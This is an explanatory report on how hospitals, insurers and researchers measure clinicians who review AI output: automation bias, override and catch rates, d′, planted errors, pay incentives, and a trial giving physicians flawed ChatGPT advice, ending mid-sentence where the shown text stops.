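# Tracking the performance of clinicians who review AI output: measures, incentives and automation bias

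## Clinicians checking AI output and why they are measured

Hospitals, screening programmes and health insurers use algorithms to mark suspicious areas on scans, warn staff about patients who may be getting worse, draft medical documents and recommend whether an insurer should pay for a treatment. In many of these uses, a clinician checks the output before it takes effect. This is AI-assisted clinical review, and the reviewer may be a radiologist, a treating doctor, a nurse or a medical director at an insurance company. The reviewer can accept the output or depart from it, which is called an override. Because nearly all of this happens on a computer, employers can record how long each reviewer spends on a case, how often they override the algorithm and, when the correct answer is known later, how often they were right. Some employers use these records to judge individuals. It is unclear whether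 this makes reviewers more or less likely to accept a wrong output, because an employer can use the same records to reward care or speed.

### A doctor signs a discharge summary

Hospital doctors write a discharge summary to tell a patient's other doctors what happened during the stay. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot of a tool that drafts the main part of the summary. Stanford researchers began the ten-week pilot in August 2025 with the 11 doctors of a 24-bed hospital unit. One of the doctors involved in the research estimated that a summary usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to write.

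The software produced its drafts at midnight. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a paper on the tool's design, a language model first writes a summary from the admission note and the final progress note. It then works through the remaining progress notes in date order, adding what seems important and tagging each new statement with its source note. A last pass looks for claims that no note supports. In the morning the doctor found the draft and a feedback form in a secure email, and could ignore the draft or edit it into the final summary. The conference abstract *MedAgentBrief* reports that doctors used 219 of 384 drafts and edited every one they used.

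One draft stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were preventive, for an unrelated condition. A family doctor reading it could have concluded that the infection was still being treated. A reviewer would have had to know the case or check the notes to notice the omission. The doctor who rated this draft thought it likely to cause moderate harm if left unedited. Independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk, so clinicians disagreed about how much the error mattered even with the full record available.

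The hospital's record system also logged the time each doctor spent in the summary. Doctors believed they were saving more than ten minutes each time, but the logs showed a saving of three minutes at most, and two of the seven doctors with earlier data for comparison had become slower. The researchers attribute the doctors' overestimate to correcting a text feeling like less work than writing one. Such a log gives the minutes spent, and comparing the draft with the signed version gives the words changed. But if a doctor leaves a sentence about antibiotics unchanged, neither measure shows whether the doctor checked it or skipped it.

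### Four kinds of review

Editing drafts, as at Stanford, is probably the fastest-growing kind of review, since it now includes notes from "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. *For the record*, a review of this technology, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something absent. The reviewer usually works for the hospital or clinic that bought the tool, but missed mistakes affect the patient and the next doctor who relies on the document.

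Clinicians have been checking AI output longest in image reading. The software marks or scores a scan, a tissue slide or a live video, and the specialist decides what is there. *Clinical AI in Radiology* explains that the radiologist reviews and edits the output before it enters the patient's record, and remains responsible for the final reading. Hospitals, private radiology groups and public screening programmes employ these reviewers. A missed cancer harms the patient and may bring a lawsuit against the doctor and the employer. A false alarm puts the patient through an unnecessary biopsy, which someone has to pay for.

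Other software monitors patient data and issues alerts. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes two scenes on a hospital ward. In one, a nurse receives the third alert of the night for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, about patients who look stable on examination. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse dismisses it by reflex. In the other, an inexperienced nurse delays reporting a patient's slow decline because the system has flagged nothing. In both scenes, the patient bears most of the risk.

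In utilization review, an insurer checks whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. An algorithm may sort the claims or predict how much care a patient should need. A medical director, a doctor paid by the insurer who normally doesn't meet the patient, then approves or denies coverage. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial saves it money unless the patient appeals and wins, and leaves the patient to pay for the treatment or go without it. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to want its reviewers to catch mainly wrong approvals, whereas a hospital has at least some financial reason to want every wrong output caught.

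Legal liability is less settled. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* lists three parties that could be liable: the physician as the final decision maker, the health care organization if it deployed an untested tool or failed to train its staff, and the developer if the system itself is flawed. These roles can overlap. For example, the English health service has its own AI discharge summary tool, in use at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London. EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool* notes that NHS England, the national body rolling out the tool, is also its manufacturer. The doctors who sign the discharge letters are responsible for their contents.

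### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It leads to errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer misses something the software failed to flag. A radiologist who calls a harmless cyst suspicious because the software did makes an error of commission. A nurse who misses a problem while waiting for an alert makes an error of omission. Many omissions happen because clinicians treat the absence of an alert, or a low risk score, as active reassurance, a mechanism described in *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI. A commission error appears in the log as an accepted output, which someone can later compare with the truth. An omission may leave no record, because the software raised no alert and the reviewer had nothing to accept or reject.

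The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, credits it to Mosier, a psychologist who studied pilots and cockpit automation in the 1990s. The cockpit software was rule-based. Users of such systems both overlooked problems that the system did not flag and acted on its incorrect advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

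Medical researchers took up the concept of automation bias as hospitals installed decision support software for tasks such as prescribing and reading electrocardiograms. Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early evidence systematically in 2012. They proposed counting only the cases in which a doctor's first judgement was correct and the system's wrong output then changed it, because a doctor who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. This isolates the software's influence, but somebody has to record the doctor's own answer before the output appears, which rarely happens in everyday review. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a pooled estimate from this older literature, reported in a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, that erroneous advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

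*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) appears to be the newest systematic review of automation bias. It covers health care, law and public administration. Recent medical reviews are broader, and their findings are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,850 articles, kept 45, and found that AI decision support improves decisions in some studies but not in others, often for unclear reasons. Of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten described over-reliance or related biases. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing the system make an error. Any account of reviewers has to include such under-reliance too, because a reviewer who overrides everything catches every wrong output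 but also discards every correct one.

Researchers disagree about what makes automation bias worse. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, says that time pressure and high workload favour it. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the evidence on time pressure ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Employers who track speed therefore can't be sure whether doing so worsens the bias. The effort of making a correction also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work. The participants were not clinicians, but clinical software often requires extra work too, because a user can accept a suggestion with one click while overriding it opens a form.

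AHRQ also separates automation bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that is usually right. When errors are rare, reviewers' attention drifts and they miss the few that occur, so a more accurate algorithm may be checked less carefully. A newer worry is that language models' confident prose may suggest more certainty than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

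### The clinician in the loop as a safeguard

Regulators know about these weaknesses and still rely on human review, for several reasons. The World Health Organization's reason is partly ethical, since its principle of human autonomy holds that final decisions should remain with people. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes this principle and notes that the EU's AI Act makes continuing human oversight a condition for deploying diagnostic AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants clinicians to be able to see what a recommendation is based on. Its guidance, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), calls for products to supply enough patient-specific information for clinicians to "review the basis for each recommendation" and apply their own judgement. Human review also has a practical purpose, because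 a central agency that tests whether a product works in general cannot test whether it works in a particular clinic for the patient who is there today. The legal article *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) notes that much of this task falls to the individual provider, who presumably knows both the patient and the setting.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in The BMJ in May 2026, disputes this reasoning. It argues that clinician review of AI output moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. In its example, a doctor sees a benign cyst on a thyroid scan, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and the doctor is liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the algorithm turns out to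 be right. The doctor's own interests therefore favour accepting the output even when the doctor's judgement is sound. The paper also argues that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, yet review requires them to look after patients while reliably finding the errors of systems whose workings they cannot inspect.

A month later, a Viewpoint in The Lancet, *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), went further. It describes human oversight as mostly symbolic and argues that liability should move from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools. One statistical argument for this is that a single doctor sees too few cases to notice when a system begins to fail for one group of patients, whereas a hospital or developer could see it in the pooled data. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical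 diagnostics*, an experiment with physicians, reaches a similar recommendation. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* raises a further concern, using the example of bone marrow samples, where AI is meant to relieve a shortage of specialists. As pathologists examine fewer samples closely, they may lose the skill they need to recognize a wrong output.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The BMJ critics deny that review is a failsafe, but review can still remove most errors, as it did in the speech recognition notes. The regulators' case requires only that a clinician with local knowledge improves on the algorithm alone. The two sides disagree mainly about how many wrong outputs reviewers catch under ordinary working conditions, and how much other protection a health service may drop because a reviewer is there. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical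 AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a commentary listing what a reviewer needs for the check to work: knowledge of the system, time to assess the output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Time is the easiest of these to measure from a log.

### Why organizations track individual reviewers

The newest reason for tracking is that clinicians may approve AI output without really checking it, so an organization needs some evidence that they do check. The April minutes in NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) record that NHS England told this advisory group it plans to audit the discharge summary tool and add controls where review times or editing behaviour suggest unsafe use. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reported that the British Medical Association had earlier received an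 assurance that a human would sign off every letter but remained concerned. NHS England presumably wants to look at behaviour as well because a signature alone is little proof that a clinician checked the letter.

The health care company Capio already does something similar in Sweden. Its AI scribe imposes a mandatory review period before a clinician can transfer a note to the patient's record, and site managers can monitor how much each site edits. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the vendor, reports a median editing time of 93 seconds, with no significant decline as clinicians grew used to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the analysis excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded editing time, including those most relevant to automation bias. Clinicians may have accepted the excluded notes unchanged,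 corrected them later in another program or thrown them away, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

Quality assurance is an older reason for measuring reviewers, since hospitals audited doctors long before AI. Hospitals want to find reviewers who need help and tools that are getting worse. At the University of California, Davis, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians who used an AI scribe. About 5% of the drafts that physicians assessed contained an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected. The average share of AI-written words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching the share of unedited notes for early signs of falling vigilance. This is reasonable for tracking trends but risky for ranking people. Notes in ear, nose and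 throat surgery needed about four times as much editing as notes in family practice, so a low editing rate may reflect the specialty rather than the doctor.

Managers also need to know how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day. They might prefer measurement to opinion because, as the Stanford logs show, a hospital that planned its shifts around the ten minutes doctors thought they were saving would have given them too much work. Handle time (the time spent or allotted per case) can then become a target. Once an employer has decided how long a case should take, it can use handle time to distinguish fast reviewers from slow ones, and can include it in bonuses and appraisals. Many American doctors already earn partly by volume, so they lose income when they spend time doubting an algorithm, whether or not anyone intended that.

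The last reason for measuring reviewers is legal defence. The US Federation of State Medical Boards declared in a 2024 policy that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI", a statement that *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes and questions. A record of careful review could protect a doctor or hospital after something goes wrong, and a record of a few seconds per case could be used against them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that researchers have found that doctors who disagree with AI could face a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A reviewer who expects a logged override to be used in court therefore has a reason to agree with the algorithm even when it is wrong.

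## The measures kept on each reviewer and what they can show

A reviewer's speed and override rate come from the log, but to know how often the reviewer is right, someone has to establish the correct answer to each case independently. This answer, called the reference standard, may come from a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of experts, and it is usually slow and expensive to get. That is probably one reason most organizations still monitor their AI tools through manual audits and periodic reviews, according to IHI's *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from a US institute for health care improvement.

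### The formulas

Suppose a reviewer checks N outputs, and W of them are wrong. The reviewer overrides K of the wrong outputs and F of the correct ones.

| Measure | Formula | Needs a reference standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Handle time | total review time ÷ N | No |
| Volume | N ÷ days worked | No |
| Override rate | (K + F) ÷ N | No |
| Catch rate | K ÷ W | Yes |
| False override rate | F ÷ (N − W) | Yes |
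| Accuracy | (K + N − W − F) ÷ N | Yes |
| d′ | z(catch rate) − z(false override rate) | Yes |

The override rate needs no reference standard because it uses only the total number of overrides, K + F. Splitting that total into K and F takes more work because it does need one. The accuracy formula assumes that overriding a wrong output produces a right decision. This holds for yes-or-no questions, but a doctor who corrects a draft or a diagnosis may replace one mistake with another, so an auditor has to judge the final decision as well.

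Handle time determines volume: a reviewer who spends six minutes on each case completes 80 in an eight-hour day, and a target of 100 leaves 4.8 minutes for each. A very short handle time can show that a reviewer did not check the output, since nobody reads a two-page summary in four seconds, but a long one doesn't show that they did, because they may have answered the phone with the record open. Moderate differences between reviewers are harder to interpret, as the faster one may be careless, experienced or working on easier cases.

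A catch rate means little without the false override rate, since a reviewer who overrides everything has a catch rate of 100%. The index d′ (pronounced "d prime") combines the two. It comes from signal detection theory, a set of methods for measuring how well someone can tell a signal from noise, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to checking AI-assisted work. The index equals z(catch rate) − z(false override rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(2.1%) is about −2.03. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer overrides wrong and correct outputs equally often, and so cannot tell them apart. The higher the d′, the better the reviewer tells them apart.

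### Three reviewers and the same 1,000 outputs

Suppose an algorithm produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and three reviewers each check all 1,000. Reviewer A accepts everything. Reviewer B catches 30 of the wrong outputs and overrides 20 correct ones. Reviewer C overrides 50 outputs at random, so the figures for C are averages.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
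| Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | 0 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Correct outputs overridden, of 950 | 0 | 20 | 47.5 |
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% | 5% |
| False override rate | 0% | 2.1% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 96% | 90.5% |
| d′ | undefined | about 2.3 | 0 |

B and C have the same override rate, although B finds most of the errors and C does no better than chance. C's accuracy is clearly lower, but B's is close to that of A, who checks nothing and so gets the algorithm's 95%. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a reviewer's accuracy depends mostly on leaving the correct ones alone.

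This problem grows as the algorithm improves. Suppose a new version makes only 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and B's catch rate and false override rate stay the same. B now catches 6 errors and wrongly overrides about 21 correct outputs, for an accuracy of about 97.5%. Reviewer A, who still accepts everything, reaches 99%. At these rates, B is less accurate than A whenever fewer than about 3.4% of outputs are wrong. An employer who ranked reviewers by accuracy would then reward A for accepting everything, even though the six errors B catches may matter far more to patients than the 21 needless overrides.

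The d′ index is also a problem for A, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of overrides in each group and one to the number of outputs. This gives A a d′ of about 0.9, which is absurd for somebody who checked nothing. It happens because there are far more correct outputs than wrong ones. An employer who uses d′ should therefore also look at the two underlying rates.

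Reviewers with the same d′ can also behave differently. A hypothetical Reviewer D is exactly as good as B at telling wrong outputs from correct ones but overrides on weaker evidence. D catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly overrides about 71 correct outputs, for an accuracy of 91.9%. The criterion, a second number from signal detection theory, measures this difference and equals −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]. It is about 0.89 for B and 0.30 for D, and a higher value means the reviewer is more reluctant to override.

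Whether B or D is the better reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold for overriding the AI. If a missed error and a needless override do equal harm, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely with a wrong output as with a correct one, because correct outputs are 19 times as common. If a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a needless override, the reviewer should override as soon as the evidence is more likely with a wrong output than with a correct one.

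Tracking could plausibly move this threshold. A reviewer who has to justify every override, or who falls behind a target by overriding, will want stronger evidence before doing so. They will then catch fewer errors without becoming worse at recognizing them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual evaluations of people working with AI, which look at their accuracy and agreement with the system, do not reveal such shifts.

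### How much of a score is luck

All these figures depend on somebody knowing which 50 outputs were wrong, and 50 is a small sample. B's catch rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result. B's false override rate of 2.1% is based on 950 cases, so its interval is much narrower, about 1.4% to 3.2%. An employer therefore has firmer evidence about B's needless overrides than about B's missed errors, even though the reviewer is there to catch errors.

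Rankings are especially unreliable. If 20 reviewers all had a true catch rate of 60% and each faced 50 wrong outputs, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 26 percentage points through luck alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between a reviewer who catches 60% and one who catches 70%, an employer would need about 360 wrong outputs per reviewer. If 5% of outputs are wrong, each reviewer would have to review more than 7,000 cases, all with a reference standard.

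Most audits are far smaller. A random audit of 50 cases contains 2.5 wrong outputs on average. More than half of such audits contain two or fewer, and about 8% contain none, in which case A and B could look equally good. An auditor can save effort by examining only the overrides, but will then never see the wrong outputs that the reviewer accepted.

The reference standard also tends to be missing for the cases that matter most. If the software and the radiologist both call a scan normal, nobody orders a biopsy, and a missed cancer is found only if it grows. A catch rate that leaves out cases without a known answer will probably be too high.

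### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have long experience with override rates, because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unsuitable doses and harmful drug interactions. A doctor overrides an alert by going ahead with the prescription. These alerts generally follow fixed rules, unlike the newer AI tools, but the measurement problem is the same. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. A hospital could take such figures as evidence of careless doctors or of useless alerts.

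Karen Nanji, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, led two of the studies in the review. In both, clinicians judged whether overrides were appropriate, meaning that the doctor had a good clinical reason to override the alert. The outpatient study covered 157,483 alerts over three years. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and about 53% of the 600 overrides the team examined were appropriate. In the other study, at a 793-bed hospital, doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

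The outpatient figures mean that for every 100 alerts, doctors overrode about 53, roughly 28 of them rightly and 25 wrongly. The override rate alone doesn't show this split. These figures are also not enough to calculate a catch rate, because the team did not judge the 47 alerts that doctors accepted. Some of those may have led a doctor to drop a drug that the patient needed. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, set out to evaluate both the alerts and what physicians did about them, which comes closer to what a catch rate requires.

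How often an override is appropriate also depends on the kind of alert. In Nanji's hospital study, 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but only 2.2% were when the software suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. By contrast, in a study of six intensive care units, which Poly and colleagues also included, doctors overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and 87.5% of the overrides examined were appropriate. About half of those alerts concerned potassium or magnesium, and the researchers considered them clinically insignificant. Doctors in the same units overrode 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but most of those overrides were inappropriate. A single target override rate for all alerts would have made little sense even within one hospital.

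In the intensive care study, a definite or possible injury from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) looked at individual prescribers, which is closer to how an employer might use the data. Among prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts in three years, it compared the 25 who overrode most often with the rest. The frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and the others 78.9%. Clinicians who did not know any individual's override rate judged 28.4% of the frequent overriders' sampled overrides appropriate, against 31.6% for the others, so the two groups were about equally good at choosing what to override.

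The override rate still had some use here. Most overrides in both groups were inappropriate, so the frequent overriders also made more inappropriate overrides, about 68 per 100 alerts compared with about 54 for the others. Cho and colleagues reasonably suggest concentrating on the small number of prescribers who account for many of the overrides. But a hospital could know that most overrides were inappropriate only after clinicians had judged the cases. If most had been appropriate, the same difference in rates might have identified the prescribers who were best at ignoring bad advice. The noise problem also appears in these data, since 93% of the prescribers had 20 or fewer kidney alerts in three years, too few to show much about any one of them.

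### What radiology groups measure

Radiology has gone further than most specialties in developing measures for AI, but these mainly measure the software and only indirectly the reviewer. One of these, the enhanced detection rate, is how often the AI finds something real that the radiologist missed. David Larson of Stanford and Jason Poff of Radiology Partners, a large US practice, used it to evaluate 13 AI models on 88,645 examinations before radiologists relied on them. The rate ranged from 0.03% to 2.28%, depending on the task.

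Larson and Poff also calculated a "gain-to-pain ratio", which compares the extra findings with the false alarms. Hall (2026) interviewed both researchers for *Pertinent Insights on Evaluating the Value of AI Models in Radiology*, and Larson described the ratio as a measure of trust, because radiologists who keep seeing false alarms stop trusting the software. A low ratio can therefore help explain a high override rate.

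Poff told Hall that 10 to 20 real cases often give a good sense of a model, especially cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree. Checking disagreements works before deployment, when the radiologist has read the scan without seeing the AI result. But after deployment, a radiologist who accepts a wrong output agrees with the AI, so the case never appears among the disagreements. To find automation bias, auditors would also have to check a sample of the agreements.

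In *Proving Value with Qualitative and Quantitative Metrics*, Kottler points out another weakness of the enhanced detection rate. When used to predict benefit, it assumes that radiologists will accept every correct AI result and ignore every wrong one. Kottler proposes comparing the rate before and after deployment, and calls the difference the enhanced detection gain. Suppose the AI finds ten brain haemorrhages that radiologists had missed in a set of old scans. If radiologists using the AI on a similar set still leave out six that it correctly marked, the gain is four. In Kottler's examples from Radiology Partners, which include brain haemorrhage and blood clots in the lungs, much of the predicted benefit did not appear.

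The radiologists rejected correct outputs for the six haemorrhages in this example, so these are false overrides. The gain therefore measures under-reliance well, but it leaves out automation bias. Poff, in *Deep Dive on Clinical AI Metrics*, acknowledges that new measures are needed for this bias and for radiologists' edits, complacency and distrust, particularly as AI begins to draft whole reports.

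For now, a common measure is concordance, the rate at which AI results and radiologists' reports agree. The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a national registry, Assess-AI, with a dashboard that shows each facility's concordance for a given algorithm next to the national rate and its 95% interval (Stjepanovic, 2025, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*). The dashboard compares facilities rather than individual radiologists, but if disagreements increase, a facility can download its cases and match them to patients and physicians on its own system. A manager could then calculate concordance for each radiologist.

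The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows practices to monitor how often users override or modify AI results, in order to find users who may need training or support and models that perform below expectations. The same override rate could reflect either problem, and the guidance does not include a way to tell which. Comparing radiologists who use the same model on similar patients would help, since a faulty model should raise everyone's override rate, not just one person's.

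Tracking concordance may also lead managers to treat agreement as success. IHI recommends tracking "user adoption", which includes whether clinicians act on a tool's recommendations, because an accurate model has no effect if they ignore it. But in IHI's own example, a model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital passed the standard statistical test and was wrong about most of the patients it flagged. Clinicians who learned to ignore it would have had low adoption figures even though their decision was fairly reasonable.

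### Planted errors

Instead of waiting for rare mistakes, an employer can add planted errors, which are cases with a known wrong output, to a reviewer's normal work. Because the employer already knows the output is wrong, each case can be counted in the reviewer's catch rate without a biopsy or an expert panel. Fifty planted errors would give the employer as many wrong outputs as 1,000 ordinary cases from the algorithm in the example.

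Airports already do something similar with the officers who inspect X-ray images of luggage. In threat image projection, which many countries require, software projects a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a real bag, records whether the officer notices it and gives immediate feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under European rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

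The measure depends on the images looking real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images from an airport with an average hit rate of 88%. The officers found 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. An officer who learns to spot such flaws can get a high score without being good at finding weapons.

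Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the regular work of 14 radiologists at a breast screening clinic who had agreed to take part. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where they knew that they were in a study and half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer is in real screening, which makes people less willing to call an ambiguous image abnormal, though the two settings differed in other ways.

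This result is a strong argument for testing reviewers during their ordinary work. A separate test set, like those mammogram readers use, is safer and easier to organize but may make reviewers look better than they are. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use planted cases to assess individuals or groups. Their study could not rate individuals, because each radiologist saw only about eight planted cases, and the team treated the whole practice as a single reader.

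Planting cases in a clinic also takes a lot of work. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, identity numbers and medical records, and then keep the false patients out of the official reports. The software alerted radiologists to a planted case only if they tried to file an abnormal result. A mistake in this process could send a report on an imaginary patient to a real doctor. Reviewers also lose time, since 50 planted cases at five minutes each take just over four hours.

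Planted cases are harder to use for testing the review of AI output, because each one also needs a believable wrong output. Planting cases is feasible for scans that a radiologist reads without meeting the patient. It is much harder for discharge summaries, because the hospital doctors who check them know their patients and would notice an invented one. The hospital would instead have to put an error into a real patient's draft summary and make sure to remove it if the doctor missed it. Few hospitals would want to defend that decision if the error harmed the patient.

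Planting errors can also change how carefully reviewers check. The planted mammograms in Evans and colleagues' study raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, which the researchers thought too small a change to affect the radiologists. Adding 50 errors to the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example would nearly double the error rate, to 9.5%, and reviewers might then check more carefully. Airports want this effect, since more frequent threats and regular feedback may keep officers alert. A hospital might want it too, but it could not then assume that reviewers would be equally careful without the planted cases.

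### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Once an employer ties pay or promotion to these measures, reviewers have a reason to change how they work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the classic economic account of this, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some much better than others. Rewarding a measured task makes the worker do more of it, and less of the others if the tasks compete for the same time or attention.

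A reviewer's job fits this model well. Suppose the reviewer divides their effort between pace and care, and the employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each completed case. The reviewer will work faster until the extra strain of going slightly faster equals the extra bonus. Care earns no bonus, so the reviewer takes only as much as other reasons motivate, such as concern for patients or fear of a lawsuit. If a faster pace makes care more tiring, a larger bonus raises pace and lowers care. Each additional unit of pace reduces care by C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂, where C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of pace adds to the strain of taking slightly more care, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of care adds to that strain.

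A fixed salary can be the best arrangement even when the employer has a good, objective measure of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. A precise measure of speed does not justify rewarding speed, because the more strongly workers respond to the reward, the less care they take. The same reasoning applies without a formal bonus if managers use a ranking, such as the insurer Cigna's productivity dashboard for its medical directors, to decide whom to promote or question.

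This argument depends on a faster pace making care harder. If it did not, for instance because better software saved the time, rewarding pace would not harm care. Clinicians also have strong motives besides money, which the model allows for, but it cannot predict how much they matter. It does explain why adding another crude target may not help. A minimum override rate would give reviewers a reason to override something, which C does as well as B, and a minimum handle time would give them a reason to leave the record open.

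Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the jobs as well as the pay, by giving easily measured tasks to some workers and hard-to-measure tasks to others. A hospital could have some clinicians work through routine cases and others recheck a sample of accepted outputs with no volume target. It could also reward reviewers for the share of planted errors they catch. That would direct effort towards finding mistakes, but it would also give reviewers a reason to learn to recognise planted cases, as some airport officers apparently have learned to do.

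## Trials that gave doctors wrong AI advice or faulty AI drafts

Researchers can plant errors more freely than hospitals can, because most of their experiments use written patient cases (vignettes), where a missed error harms no patient. Researchers also know which outputs are wrong and can give them to only some doctors. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck is then the effect of the errors.

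### ChatGPT advice with inserted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians, published in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o on each one. Half of the physicians got error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

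The score covered physicians' reasoning as well as their final answers. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

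Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The gap was similar for the diagnosis physicians considered most likely, with accuracy of 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the harm from each error, since both groups had correct advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points rather than 14. If the physicians who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected by the errors, the gap among those who did consult it would be about 40 points. Both figures are rough, but they come closer to measuring how much a reviewer's judgement suffers when the AI output is wrong, which is what a hospital needs to know.

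The result is discouraging for organizations that rely on training to keep reviewers alert. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done worse, so the result doesn't show that training is useless.

### Automation bias or ordinary wrong information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial, arguing that it showed the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than a bias specific to automation. A doctor may do just as badly after reading a mistaken referral letter or hearing a colleague's mistaken opinion. The trial's results cannot rule this out, because all its advice came from ChatGPT.

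The missing comparison is a group of physicians who receive the same wrong advice but believe that a human colleague wrote it. A full test needs four groups, because the correct advice also has to come from both sources. The loss specific to automation would then be:

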